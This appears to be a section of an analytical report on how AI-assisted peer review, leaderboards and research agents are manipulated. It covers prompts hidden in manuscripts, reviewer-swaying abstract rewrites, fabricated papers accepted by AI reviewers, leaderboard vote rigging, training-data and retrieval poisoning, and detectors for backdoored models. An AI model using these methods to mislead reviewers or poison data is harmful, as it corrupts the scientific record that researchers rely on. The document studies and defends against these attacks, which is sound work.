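Suppose, for example, that a model averages 50% across 24 tasks and the leader averages 80%. The model trails by 30 points per task, or 720 in total, and gains 50 points for each task on which it reaches 100%, so 15 such tasks are enough to overtake the leader. If models are ranked by mean win rate instead, and the model beats half of its rivals on each task while the leader beats 95%, the gap is 45 points per task and overtaking the leader takes 22 tasks. However, the mean win rate has drawbacks too, because small differences in score can decide who wins a comparison.

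Other leaderboards rank models by votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An attacker can try to recognise which answer came from a favoured model and vote for it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. In a simulation, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that an attacker gains more by also voting on comparisons between other models. The ranking system calculates all ratings together, so a rival's loss can raise the favoured model's rank.

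The manipulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) was simulated and did not affect the public ranking. The researchers told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its staff on defences. Possible measures include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote, and looking for suspicious patterns.

A high leaderboard rank can also spread a harmful model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) examines attackers who plant unwanted behaviour in a model and then try to rank it highly so that more people download it. A research agent that picks the top-ranked open model would then be using the harmful one.

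### Benchmarks that score research and reviews

Some benchmarks score research ideas or reviews, which have no single correct answer. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026) presents one for AI systems that propose explanations in materials and battery science. Its developers tried to cheat it with 75 answers in each of three styles: stuffed with jargon, repeating the problem's terms, or padded with long false reasoning. None of the styles raised the overall score. Repeating the problem's terms raised the subscore for how well an answer fits the problem, but the answers lost more on other subscores. An agent that used only the fit subscore would have rated these empty answers more highly.

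These were attempts to fool an unaltered benchmark. Neither this test nor the hostile-benchmark experiments altered a benchmark that scores AI reviewers, but the arithmetic would be the same as for methods A and B. Suppose one AI reviewer agrees with a conference's past decisions on 350 of 500 papers and another agrees on 340. Changing the recorded decisions on six papers where only the first agreed would put the second ahead, 346 to 344.

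The changed decisions would be hard to spot, either by reading them or by screening item statistics, because human committees often disagree and a surprising rejection looks normal. But where a conference publishes its decisions, as ICLR does, anyone can find all six by comparing the benchmark's answer key with the official record.

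## Manuscripts written to sway AI reviewers, and their return to the literature

Authors can write a manuscript in a way that makes an AI reviewer rate it more highly than it deserves, so even a conference's official decisions may reflect manipulation. The immediate effect is limited to one paper's review. But once the authors post the paper on a preprint server, or a journal publishes it, research agents can cite it, AI reviewers can compare other manuscripts with it, and developers can train models on it. If the paper's results are false, acceptance also makes them look more reliable than they would in a preprint.

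### From 17 preprints to a retracted article

A language model receives its instructions and the document under review as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Some authors exploit this by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 arXiv preprints contained such instructions. The authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, and most of the papers were in computer science.

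Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again six days later and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to write a favourable review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Such a list would be the hardest to detect from the review, because the review would still contain some criticism.

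Lin searched the web for a few known phrases and would have missed messages worded differently, so 18 is a minimum. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers, including SSRN, and nothing in published papers. By November 2026 there were cases both on SSRN and in published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a message to AI reviewers in a figure in an SSRN preprint. The journal version of that paper did not contain the message.

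Another paper was published with a hidden message still in its data availability statement, and readers discovered the message only afterwards. On 19 November 2026, Taylor & Francis announced that it had retracted the article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. Its five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had put the message in the revised manuscript.

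According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, the practice apparently began with a social media post in November 2024, in which a researcher at Nvidia suggested hidden messages as protection against harsh AI reviews. In Nikkei's report, one author defended the messages as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap only needs an instruction that reveals the use of AI, whereas the instructions in all 18 preprints would benefit their authors. The argument is convincing, since a neutral instruction would expose such reviewers just as well.

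### How strongly hidden messages affect a review

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues), published in JAMA Network Open in January 2026, reports a controlled test using four versions of a urology paper. One version had no deliberate flaws, and the others had flaws in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three small, older models reviewed each version with and without a hidden message, 30 times per condition, and scored it from 1 to 5. They completed this full set of reviews twice, with neutral instructions and with instructions to be strict.

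| Model | Average score without the message, neutral instructions | Average score with the message, neutral instructions | Recommended acceptance with the message, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 | Near 0% |

With neutral instructions, the message raised the share of acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript and gave higher scores with the message than without it, although it looks resistant in the last column.

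The hidden message also made the models miss more flaws. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Nearly all of this drop came from the methods section, where the share fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. For flaws in the results and discussion, the share was below 0.5% even without the message.

Repeating a review 30 times shows how consistently a model responds to one paper, but not how it would respond to others. Newer models may also be harder to manipulate. In Lin's informal test of a chatbot, hidden messages had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review. That request goes further than Choi and colleagues' strict instructions, which left the model free to recommend acceptance. For evidence from outside medicine, Lin cites a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

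### Conferences that set the same trap for reviewers

ICML 2026 used hidden text to enforce its ban on reviewers' use of language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that the conference had rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules. These papers were about 2% of submissions, which Semafor misreported as 2% of authors.

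The trap identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Two versions of the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues give different numbers for how many of these reviewers had papers rejected, 506 in one and 398 in the other. Both versions describe them as reciprocal reviewers, who have to review because they submitted a paper. The numbers would be consistent if the other 108 had reviewed without that obligation. ICML also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted all of their reviews.

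Lin cites a 2025 study, co-written by Nihar Shah, of hidden instructions to include telltale phrases in a review. Shah later led the effort at ICML. The instructions worked in 98.6% of cases across several models, and in over 94% after a person had paraphrased the review. Finding the phrases in a review is also more direct evidence than a judgment about its writing style, because they come from text in the specific file the reviewer received.

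NeurIPS 2026 adopted the method too. It lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbids them to upload the papers, which are confidential. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He told reporters that he had discovered the hidden text in one paper by converting it to another file format, and had recommended rejecting the paper because he thought its authors were cheating. He withdrew his objection to the paper after finding similar text in a second one. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) recounts the dispute.

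Auer's mistake shows a drawback of the method. Once organisers add hidden text to every paper, a reviewer who finds some can no longer assume that the authors put it there. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who never asked might have penalised them. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the same text in all four papers she reviewed, argues that the method does little about the larger problems of peer review. Shah calls it feasible and cites the hundreds of people it caught at ICML.

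The choice of phrases also matters, because those reported from NeurIPS are ordinary academic wording that an honest reviewer could easily write. If two phrases each appeared in 1% of reviews, independently of each other, both would appear by chance in one review in 10,000, or about eight reviews at a conference with as many reviews as ICLR 2026. If a rejection depends on the result, organisers need rarer combinations or a person to check each case.

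### Better scores from a rewritten abstract

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their program had a language model write new versions, tested them on an AI reviewer, and kept whichever scored best. It used three styles of rewriting: preserving the meaning exactly, writing a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. For a ten-page paper, the process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

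The main test used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed each paper eight times before the change and eight times after. Li and colleagues counted a success if the average score rose and a statistical test put the probability of such a result by chance below 5%. At least one of the three styles succeeded for about 38% of papers. Because each paper had three chances to succeed, luck alone could have produced successes for up to 15% of papers, so most of the successes appear to be real.

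The gains of 1.31 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT are averages over the successful cases only. If the other papers had gained nothing, the averages over the whole set would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3 points. These are close to the average gain of 0.45 points that *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites for rewriting papers without changing their scientific content.

Among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, the success rate was above 50%. Part of this could be regression to the mean. Some papers were in this group because their first eight reviews happened to be unusually harsh, and their scores would have risen in a second round even with the old abstract. Li and colleagues could have measured this by having the AI reviewer review the unchanged papers again.

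The attack also worked, although less often, when a different model or different reviewing instructions produced the final scores, so an author does not need to know which AI reviewer a conference uses. Journal articles were harder to influence. On 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, whose abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text, the fresh-abstract style succeeded on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT. One success in 20 is what chance would produce at a 5% threshold.

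The rewritten abstracts raised the marks for soundness and contribution more than the marks for presentation, although the experiments were the same. A clearer abstract may deserve a better mark for presentation, and even for contribution if the old version hid an important result. But the new abstracts were no easier to read by the team's measure, and those in the most successful style were slightly less fluent. Li and colleagues assume that human experts would value the two versions equally, but they did not ask any.

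### Why a filter for hidden text would not help

A program can find hidden text by comparing a file's contents with what a reader can see. This does not work on an abstract rewritten to sway an AI reviewer, because every word is visible and the sentences are ordinary academic English. The editor normally sees only the final version, not the drafts the authors rejected or their reasons. Even with all the drafts, an editor would have trouble distinguishing manipulation from the revision expected of every author.

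Software that detects AI-written text would catch some of these abstracts, but it would also flag honest authors who used a language model to correct their English. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, point out that rewriting an entire paper with a model breaks no current conference policy, so an author could openly declare it. They call the practice "paper laundering" and found that a single rewrite raised scores, even with no search for the best version.

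The number of language model requests needed for a targeted search has fallen quickly. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had already raised scores by paraphrasing abstracts and testing each version. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) estimates that this method required more than 2,000 requests per paper. Authors could also alter a paper's figures, since *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a test in which this alone changed the scores.

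A conference could make its AI reviewer less sensitive to such changes by having the model judge the methods and results before it reads the abstract, or by comparing the model's scores for several neutral paraphrases of the abstract. The experiments tested neither precaution, and an author who knew about them could optimise against them too.

### Fabricated papers with acceptable scores

These rewriting experiments used complete papers and left their results unchanged. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers whose experiments had never taken place. GPT-5 received a topic in AI research, invented data and figures, and wrote a complete paper around them. Each paper used either one or all of five techniques for making weak or false work look convincing. The team excluded hidden messages and gave GPT-5 no feedback from the reviewers.

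Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers, and the team averaged their scores. To set acceptance thresholds, the team first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 brought the models' acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's 31.73%. The team also set a second threshold, 6.667, above which human reviewers had accepted an estimated half or more of the real papers.

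| What the fabricated papers did | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compared the method only with convenient rivals | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Included a proof with a concealed gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
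| Did all of these | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The 82.0% in the abstract is the result for the most successful approach at the lower threshold. The score is an average of three whole numbers, so the next possible value below 7 is 6.667. A paper drops from 7 to 6.667 if one model gives it one point less.

The figures at the stricter threshold are easier to interpret, because about 32% of real papers would pass it. Fabricated papers with extraordinary claims passed about twice as often. Fabricated papers with selective comparisons passed no more often than real submissions, but the reviewer should have rejected every fabricated paper. Every fabricated paper used at least one of the five approaches, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

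The models sometimes raised a concern about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. For o3, this happened with 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the approach. The reported rate for o4-mini is 100% under three of the six conditions, but o4-mini flagged only 2.4% to 5.7% of the papers in those conditions, probably between two and five in each. The evidence from o3 is much stronger because it flagged papers far more often.

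Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look, because a reviewer can ask for missing data and still think the paper deserves acceptance if the authors supply it. GPT-5 classified which comments counted as integrity concerns, so the result also depends on how broadly it applied the term. But a conference that used only the scores would miss the warning in either case. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper with such a warning only if a senior reviewer approves it.

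Telling the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one warning rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. The team does not report acceptance rates separately for real and fabricated papers, so the extra accepted papers may be real or fabricated. When asked only to detect fabrication, without writing a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

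These acceptance rates come from a simulation with models from 2025, and no human referee read the papers. People might have spotted some of the fabrications, but they tend to trust that authors ran the experiments they describe. The models could not search the literature or run code, though the AAAI-26 system could to a limited extent. Neither ability would necessarily reveal invented measurements that are plausible and match the paper's description of them.

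### A literature that is skewed without an attacker

If a fabricated paper is accepted, it joins a literature that already makes research look more successful than it is. Scientists are less likely to write up an experiment that found no effect, and journals are less likely to publish it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a paper at ICML 2026, proposes a measure of this distortion called the null result gap:

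Δ = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true | published)

The gap is the share of published hypotheses that papers report as successful minus the share that are true, or at least hold up when other scientists repeat the study. In psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92%. A large project repeated 100 studies and confirmed about 36% of them, so the gap is about 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 92% in this subtraction is Chauhan's assumption, and only the second number comes from the replication project. A failed replication also does not prove the original claim false, since the second study may have been too small or may have differed in some important way. Chauhan presents 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology as order-of-magnitude estimates. Both rely heavily on attempts to repeat laboratory research on cancer, so the gap between them indicates how uncertain the measure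 is.

The gap also does not directly count missing null results. Suppose scientists test 100 hypotheses, 40 of which are true, and publish only those 40 as successes. The gap is zero because everything in print is correct, but the 60 failures are missing. A research agent that reads this literature could propose any of the 60 again.

Chauhan's second measure, the amplification index, describes how an automated research system might make the distortion worse:

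A = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

The three factors represent the bias towards positive results added by searching for papers, writing a text from them, and automatically evaluating that text. A factor of 1 means that the stage adds no bias. Chauhan sets the factors at 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a product of about 2.18. With lower values of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the product is about 1.52.

Chauhan chose these factors after reading studies of related biases, such as one in which language models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26% to 73% of summaries. Nobody measured the factors in a working research agent. The model also requires every factor to be at least 1, so no stage can correct the bias. An agent that searches for failed replications might have a factor below 1.

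Chauhan's factor for search may count the same bias twice, because it is based partly on evidence that journals publish strong results more often, which is already one cause of the null result gap. The other evidence is more relevant, because authors often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, where search tools look.

The paper also uses the name "amplification index" for two quantities. One is the product of 2.18, and the other is that product multiplied by the gap of 0.56, which gives 1.22 for psychology. The 1.22 cannot be a new null result gap, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan interprets it as a sign that the system has almost no incentive left to report failures, but the calculation does not measure incentives. The model is useful for showing that small biases in the same direction multiply, but much less useful as a forecast.

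Chauhan's example, which does not depend on these numbers, is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. Many published studies supported it, but a large 2016 replication by several laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieves only the earlier studies could cite real papers accurately and still recommend a programme based on an effect that may not exist.

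### From an accepted paper to a retrieved source

Unpublished null results also make fabricated papers harder to expose. Suppose AI reviewers accept a fabricated paper about a new way to train models. Five laboratories try the method and get no improvement, but none publishes the result. A research agent that searches for the method then finds the fabricated paper and no evidence against it.

The agent then writes a paper that cites the first one, and a second agent cites both. A third agent finds three papers that support the method, although only the first claims to have tested it and nobody ran that test. Chauhan calls this "ghost evidence accumulation", and uses "replication laundering" for cases where a later system counts such a citation as independent confirmation.

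Experiments and incidents support some steps in this chain. *BadScientist* shows that AI reviewers can give fabricated papers acceptable scores, and the journal article that cited a preprint about bixonimania shows that false material can enter a real author's reference list. Chauhan also cites tests of how chatbots handle retracted papers. In one, ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and none of the reports mentioned these problems. In another, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers.

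The complete loop remains hypothetical, since no experiment in these studies follows a fabricated paper through acceptance and retrieval into new research. Chauhan acknowledges that the case for replication laundering rests on how the systems work, not on direct observation. The loop's speed is also unknown, and would depend on how many fabricated papers conferences accept, how often agents retrieve them, and how many of the resulting papers become sources in turn.

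To reduce the distortion, Chauhan proposes databases of null results that machines can search. In the invented example, they would let the agent find the five failed attempts, provided that the laboratories had a reason to record them. A second proposal is to score research agents on their use of retracted work:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all papers cited as support)

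An agent that supports its claims with 40 papers, two of which are retracted, would score 0.95 if it gave no warning. Retractions are rare, so most agents would score close to 1 on ordinary topics, and the test is most useful in fields with many disputed papers. The test also depends on somebody having found the problem, so an agent that relied entirely on fabricated papers would score 1 until a journal retracted one of them.

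## Detecting poisoned text and backdoored models

Readers can spot a changed decision by checking a conference's public record, but most poisoned text has no official copy to compare it with, so a defender has to recognise it from its content or its effects. That can happen when a developer assembles a training corpus, when a search returns a passage, when a trained model is ready for use, or after somebody notices a false answer. Researchers have tested most detectors on web text or short factual questions. Two exceptions are Yang and colleagues, who tried to filter false abstracts out of a medical collection, and Li and colleagues, whose tests of defences included a backdoored AI reviewer. Wang and colleagues' experiments on AI review measured attacks, not detectors.

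### What ordinary corpus filters let through

Developers of language models already discard most of the web pages they download. They apply rules about length, repetition and symbols, drop pages in the wrong language, and use a small program to score how well the rest are written. These filters could also remove poisoned text, though nobody designed them to. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted text would survive such filtering if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites.

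The team worked on stored copies of pages, so it altered no live site. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The team replaced these with short planted questions and answers, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text. The three filters then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training text is therefore:

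0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to create a simple backdoor. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The filters hardly distinguish poisoned pages from ordinary ones. They discarded about 94% of the poisoned pages and 92.8% of pages with their original comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. A fabricated abstract in good academic English would probably pass more easily than a page of comments, since the filters favor careful writing and do not check whether statements are true.

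Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In another test, rewriting removed the planted signal from less natural texts, such as ones meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Rewriting may therefore protect against some backdoors, but it would protect much less against a false scientific finding.

### Searching for unusual documents

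A developer can also look for poison directly with an anomaly detector, which scores each text by how much it differs from the rest of the collection. The developer then inspects or removes the texts with the highest scores. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several such detectors on 5,040 ordinary examples from a mathematics training set and 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model reveal private data later. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, and also asked a language model to judge each example's quality, relevance and safety.

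Most versions of these methods found none of the poisoned examples, while picking 2% of the collection at random would have found about two. The poisoned examples were on topic, well written and free of harmful content, so they were not unusual in any way the detectors measured. A poisoned review that discusses the actual paper and changes only the verdict would be hard to find for the same reason.

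Yang and colleagues got a similar result with scientific text. They used GPT-4 to separate real medical abstracts from false ones written by their generator, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed even at a strict setting. The false abstracts described plausible experiments, and GPT-4 had no way to check whether anyone had carried them out.

A better filter could be useful even if it raised many false alarms. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million harmless ones. A platform could not accuse uploaders from these flags alone, but a developer can drop every flagged document and lose only 1% of the corpus. That leaves 25 poisoned documents, and the attack by Souly and colleagues failed even with 100. But an attacker who knew the filter's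 detection rate could plant ten times as many documents or, if the filter was public, test drafts against it until they passed.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of the training data

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues examined what happens when medical falsehoods get past such filters. According to TechSpot, they used The Pile, a public corpus on which many developers have trained language models, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

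The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and put it into altered copies of The Pile, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies made more false statements about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the team had not targeted, so checking only the targeted topics would have underestimated the damage.

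The team then lowered the amount of misinformation to look for a harmless level. At 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, describes the effect at this level as a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Neither account gives the clean model's rate, which a reader needs to judge how alarming the result is. If both figures describe the same answers and the increase is in percentage points, the clean model gave bad answers a little over 2% of the time, and the poison roughly tripled that rate. If the increase is relative, the clean model's rate was already near 7%, and the poison made little difference.

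NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. That is probably a mistake, because outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4 from scratch. In TechSpot's account, Llama 2 appears only in an estimate of what a larger attack would cost. Llama 2's training data contained 2 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The team estimated that a language model could write these articles for less than $100. The estimate assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text. If it depends more on the number of poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors, an attacker might need far fewer articles.

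The five medical benchmarks that the team tried did not reveal the damage, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can answer exam-style questions, and a model can do that while repeating falsehoods on a few topics in longer answers. Neither changing the instructions nor training the models further to follow instructions repaired the damage.

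### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's output instead of its training data. Their program finds medical terms in an answer and compares the relations between them with a biomedical knowledge graph. For a claim that a drug treats a disease, for example, the program looks for that link in the graph. It does not need access to the model or its training data, so it could also screen a manuscript or a report by a research agent.

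The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the team's test. The review article gives the check's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, as 81.3%, although the combined score in the same sentence implies about 80.3%. For every 92 harmful passages it caught, the check wrongly flagged 21 to 23 harmless ones. If a smaller share of passages were harmful than in the test, a larger share of the alarms would be false, as with the audit of datasets described earlier. The team tested the check on answers from medical language models, not on research papers.

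If the check flags every relation missing from the graph, it would have caught the claims about bixonimania, but it would also flag a correct report of a newly discovered disease. If it flags only statements that contradict the graph, it would miss an invented disease. An attacker could also keep the relation true and falsify something the graph may not record, such as the dose.

Experts can compile the graph by hand, but it will lag behind new research. Software can build a more current one from published papers, but then false papers can get into the graph that is supposed to expose them. Yang and colleagues poisoned a graph with a single false abstract, and a check based on that graph could have confirmed the attacker's claim.

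Yang and colleagues also found that a graph built from peer-reviewed articles was harder to poison than one of the same size built from biology preprints, and that larger, more varied graphs were harder to poison than small ones. Rare and new drugs were the easiest to promote. Removing suspicious links before the ranking clearly weakened the attack only at the strictest of the three settings tested. Stricter settings also remove more true links, which may include the only one a new drug has.

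Graphs built by software can also be unreliable without an attacker. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, gave four language models the same 9,978 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy and identical instructions. For any two of the resulting graphs, only 6% to 11% of the links found in either one appeared in both. At 10% overlap, two graphs of 30,000 links each would share about 5,450, so each would lack more than 80% of the other's links. Some of the disagreement may come from different names for the same thing, but a claim that fails the check against one graph might still pass it against another built from the same abstracts.

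### Filters between the search and the answer

A system that retrieves documents can filter passages before its language model reads them. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) built such a filter against PoisonedRAG, an attack whose planted passages must both match a question and supply a false answer. To do both in a short text, an attacker tends to repeat words from the question and the answer, whereas an ordinary encyclopaedia passage usually covers other matters too.

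The filter first has a small language model answer the question from one passage alone. It then looks in the passage for words close in meaning to those in the question or in this provisional answer, and calculates:

density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

If a passage has 50 different words and matching words occur 15 times, its density is 0.3. This is above the team's standard limit of 0.2, so the filter drops the passage. A passage with 120 different words and the same 15 occurrences has a density of 0.125, so the filter keeps it. A second version of the filter combines the density with other measures, including perplexity, and uses a small trained classifier to decide whether to drop a passage.

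The table shows results for GPT-4 answering questions from three public sets of general questions. In each cell, the first number is the share of questions for which the attacker's answer appeared, and the second is the share for which the correct answer did.

| Condition | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted passages | 9.0% / 90.8% | 5.0% / 85.1% | 2.0% / 83.3% |
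| Planted passages, no filter | 90.0% / 0.0% | 82.4% / 17.3% | 87.0% / 11.9% |
| Density filter | 9.0% / 87.0% | 9.0% / 84.0% | 3.0% / 81.8% |
| Trained filter | 9.1% / 90.5% | 6.0% / 84.9% | 3.0% / 81.0% |

Both filters removed almost all of the attack's effect, but the test made their task easier than it would be in practice. By design, each search returned two planted and two clean passages, and the model received two of the four, so a perfect filter always had enough clean passages to pass on. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, and a filter would have had few clean ones left. To find enough, the system would have to retrieve many more candidates and run the small model on each.

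Edemacu and colleagues say accuracy fell mainly because the filters dropped clean passages, but they do not report how often this happened. In their conclusion, they put the loss at no more than 0.2%. That matches the result for the trained filter with GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, but Llama 3 with the same filter answered only 54.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66.5% when no poisoned passages had been planted.

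The results are also sensitive to the density limit. On MS-MARCO, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 cut correct answers from 84.0% to 62.4%, while raising it to 0.3 increased the attack's success rate from 9% to 20%. An attacker who knew the limit could write longer passages with more varied wording, although these might rank lower in the search. The team tested its filters only against PoisonedRAG and not on scientific papers. A good abstract states its question and answer in a few sentences, so a density filter might well discard the most relevant papers.

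Language models can screen passages for other signs of manipulation, but this requires extra model calls. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only pages with user-written content would increase their research agents' model calls by 7% to 11%. That would suit an agent that reads a few forums, but the check would skip a planted preprint.

### One vote per passage

Another approach tolerates some poisoned passages without identifying them. The system gives the model one passage at a time, collects an answer for each, and takes the most common answer. A poisoned passage can then affect only one of the answers being counted.

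Suppose a search returns ten passages, and four are poisoned to support the same false answer. If the six unpoisoned passages all support the correct answer, it wins by six votes to four. If they split three, two and one among different answers, the false answer wins with four votes. If five support the correct answer and one contains an error, the attacker can make the four poisoned passages support the same error and force a tie at five votes each.

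A simple bound shows when the result is safe. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and p the largest number of passages that an attacker could have planted. The winner is certain to be the answer that a clean search would have produced if:

v₁ − v₂ > 2p

Each planted passage may have added a vote for the winner and displaced a clean passage that would have voted for the runner-up, so it can have changed the gap between them by at most two votes. The answer is therefore safe against up to four planted passages if all ten passages agree, and up to two if the vote is eight to two.

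In the example with six honest votes and four poisoned ones, the correct answer wins, but the system has no way to confirm that it is correct. A gap of two votes does not meet the condition even for one planted passage. The bound guarantees only that the answer matches the one from a clean search, so it does not help if the honest literature is wrong. It also requires a limit on p, which nobody can calculate from the passages themselves. Edemacu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier defence by Xiang and colleagues that combines several responses. They point out that an attacker can add enough poisoned texts to outnumber the honest ones.

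Voting works well for short factual questions, whose answers are easy to compare. It works less well for literature reviews, where a conclusion may depend on combining one paper's method with another paper's measurements, so that neither passage supports it alone. Voting is a poor way to judge novelty, because if one of ten retrieved papers already contains a manuscript's main result, the manuscript is not new, even if the other nine don't mention that result. An AI reviewer therefore has to take that one paper seriously, which means that a single planted paper can also mislead it.

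The vote would not have helped with bixonimania in April 2024 either, because all the pages about it then came from the same team. For a new or obscure subject, the system could refuse to answer unless several independent groups had published on it. That would stop some false claims, but it would also hide genuine findings that nobody has replicated yet.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

It is too late to filter out poisoned data once a developer has trained a model on it, and someone who wants to use the model may not have the data at all. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a defender can find in that situation. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous text as safe, and writing negatively about a particular person.

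The defender in these tests can examine the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean version of the model, and does not know the trigger or whether there is a backdoor. These assumptions are more realistic than those of many earlier studies, in which the defender already knew something about the trigger or had a trusted model for comparison. They would also fit a conference testing an AI reviewer from an outside developer, because the conference would know to look for undeserved praise or criticism but not which words might trigger it.

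The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate triggers into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

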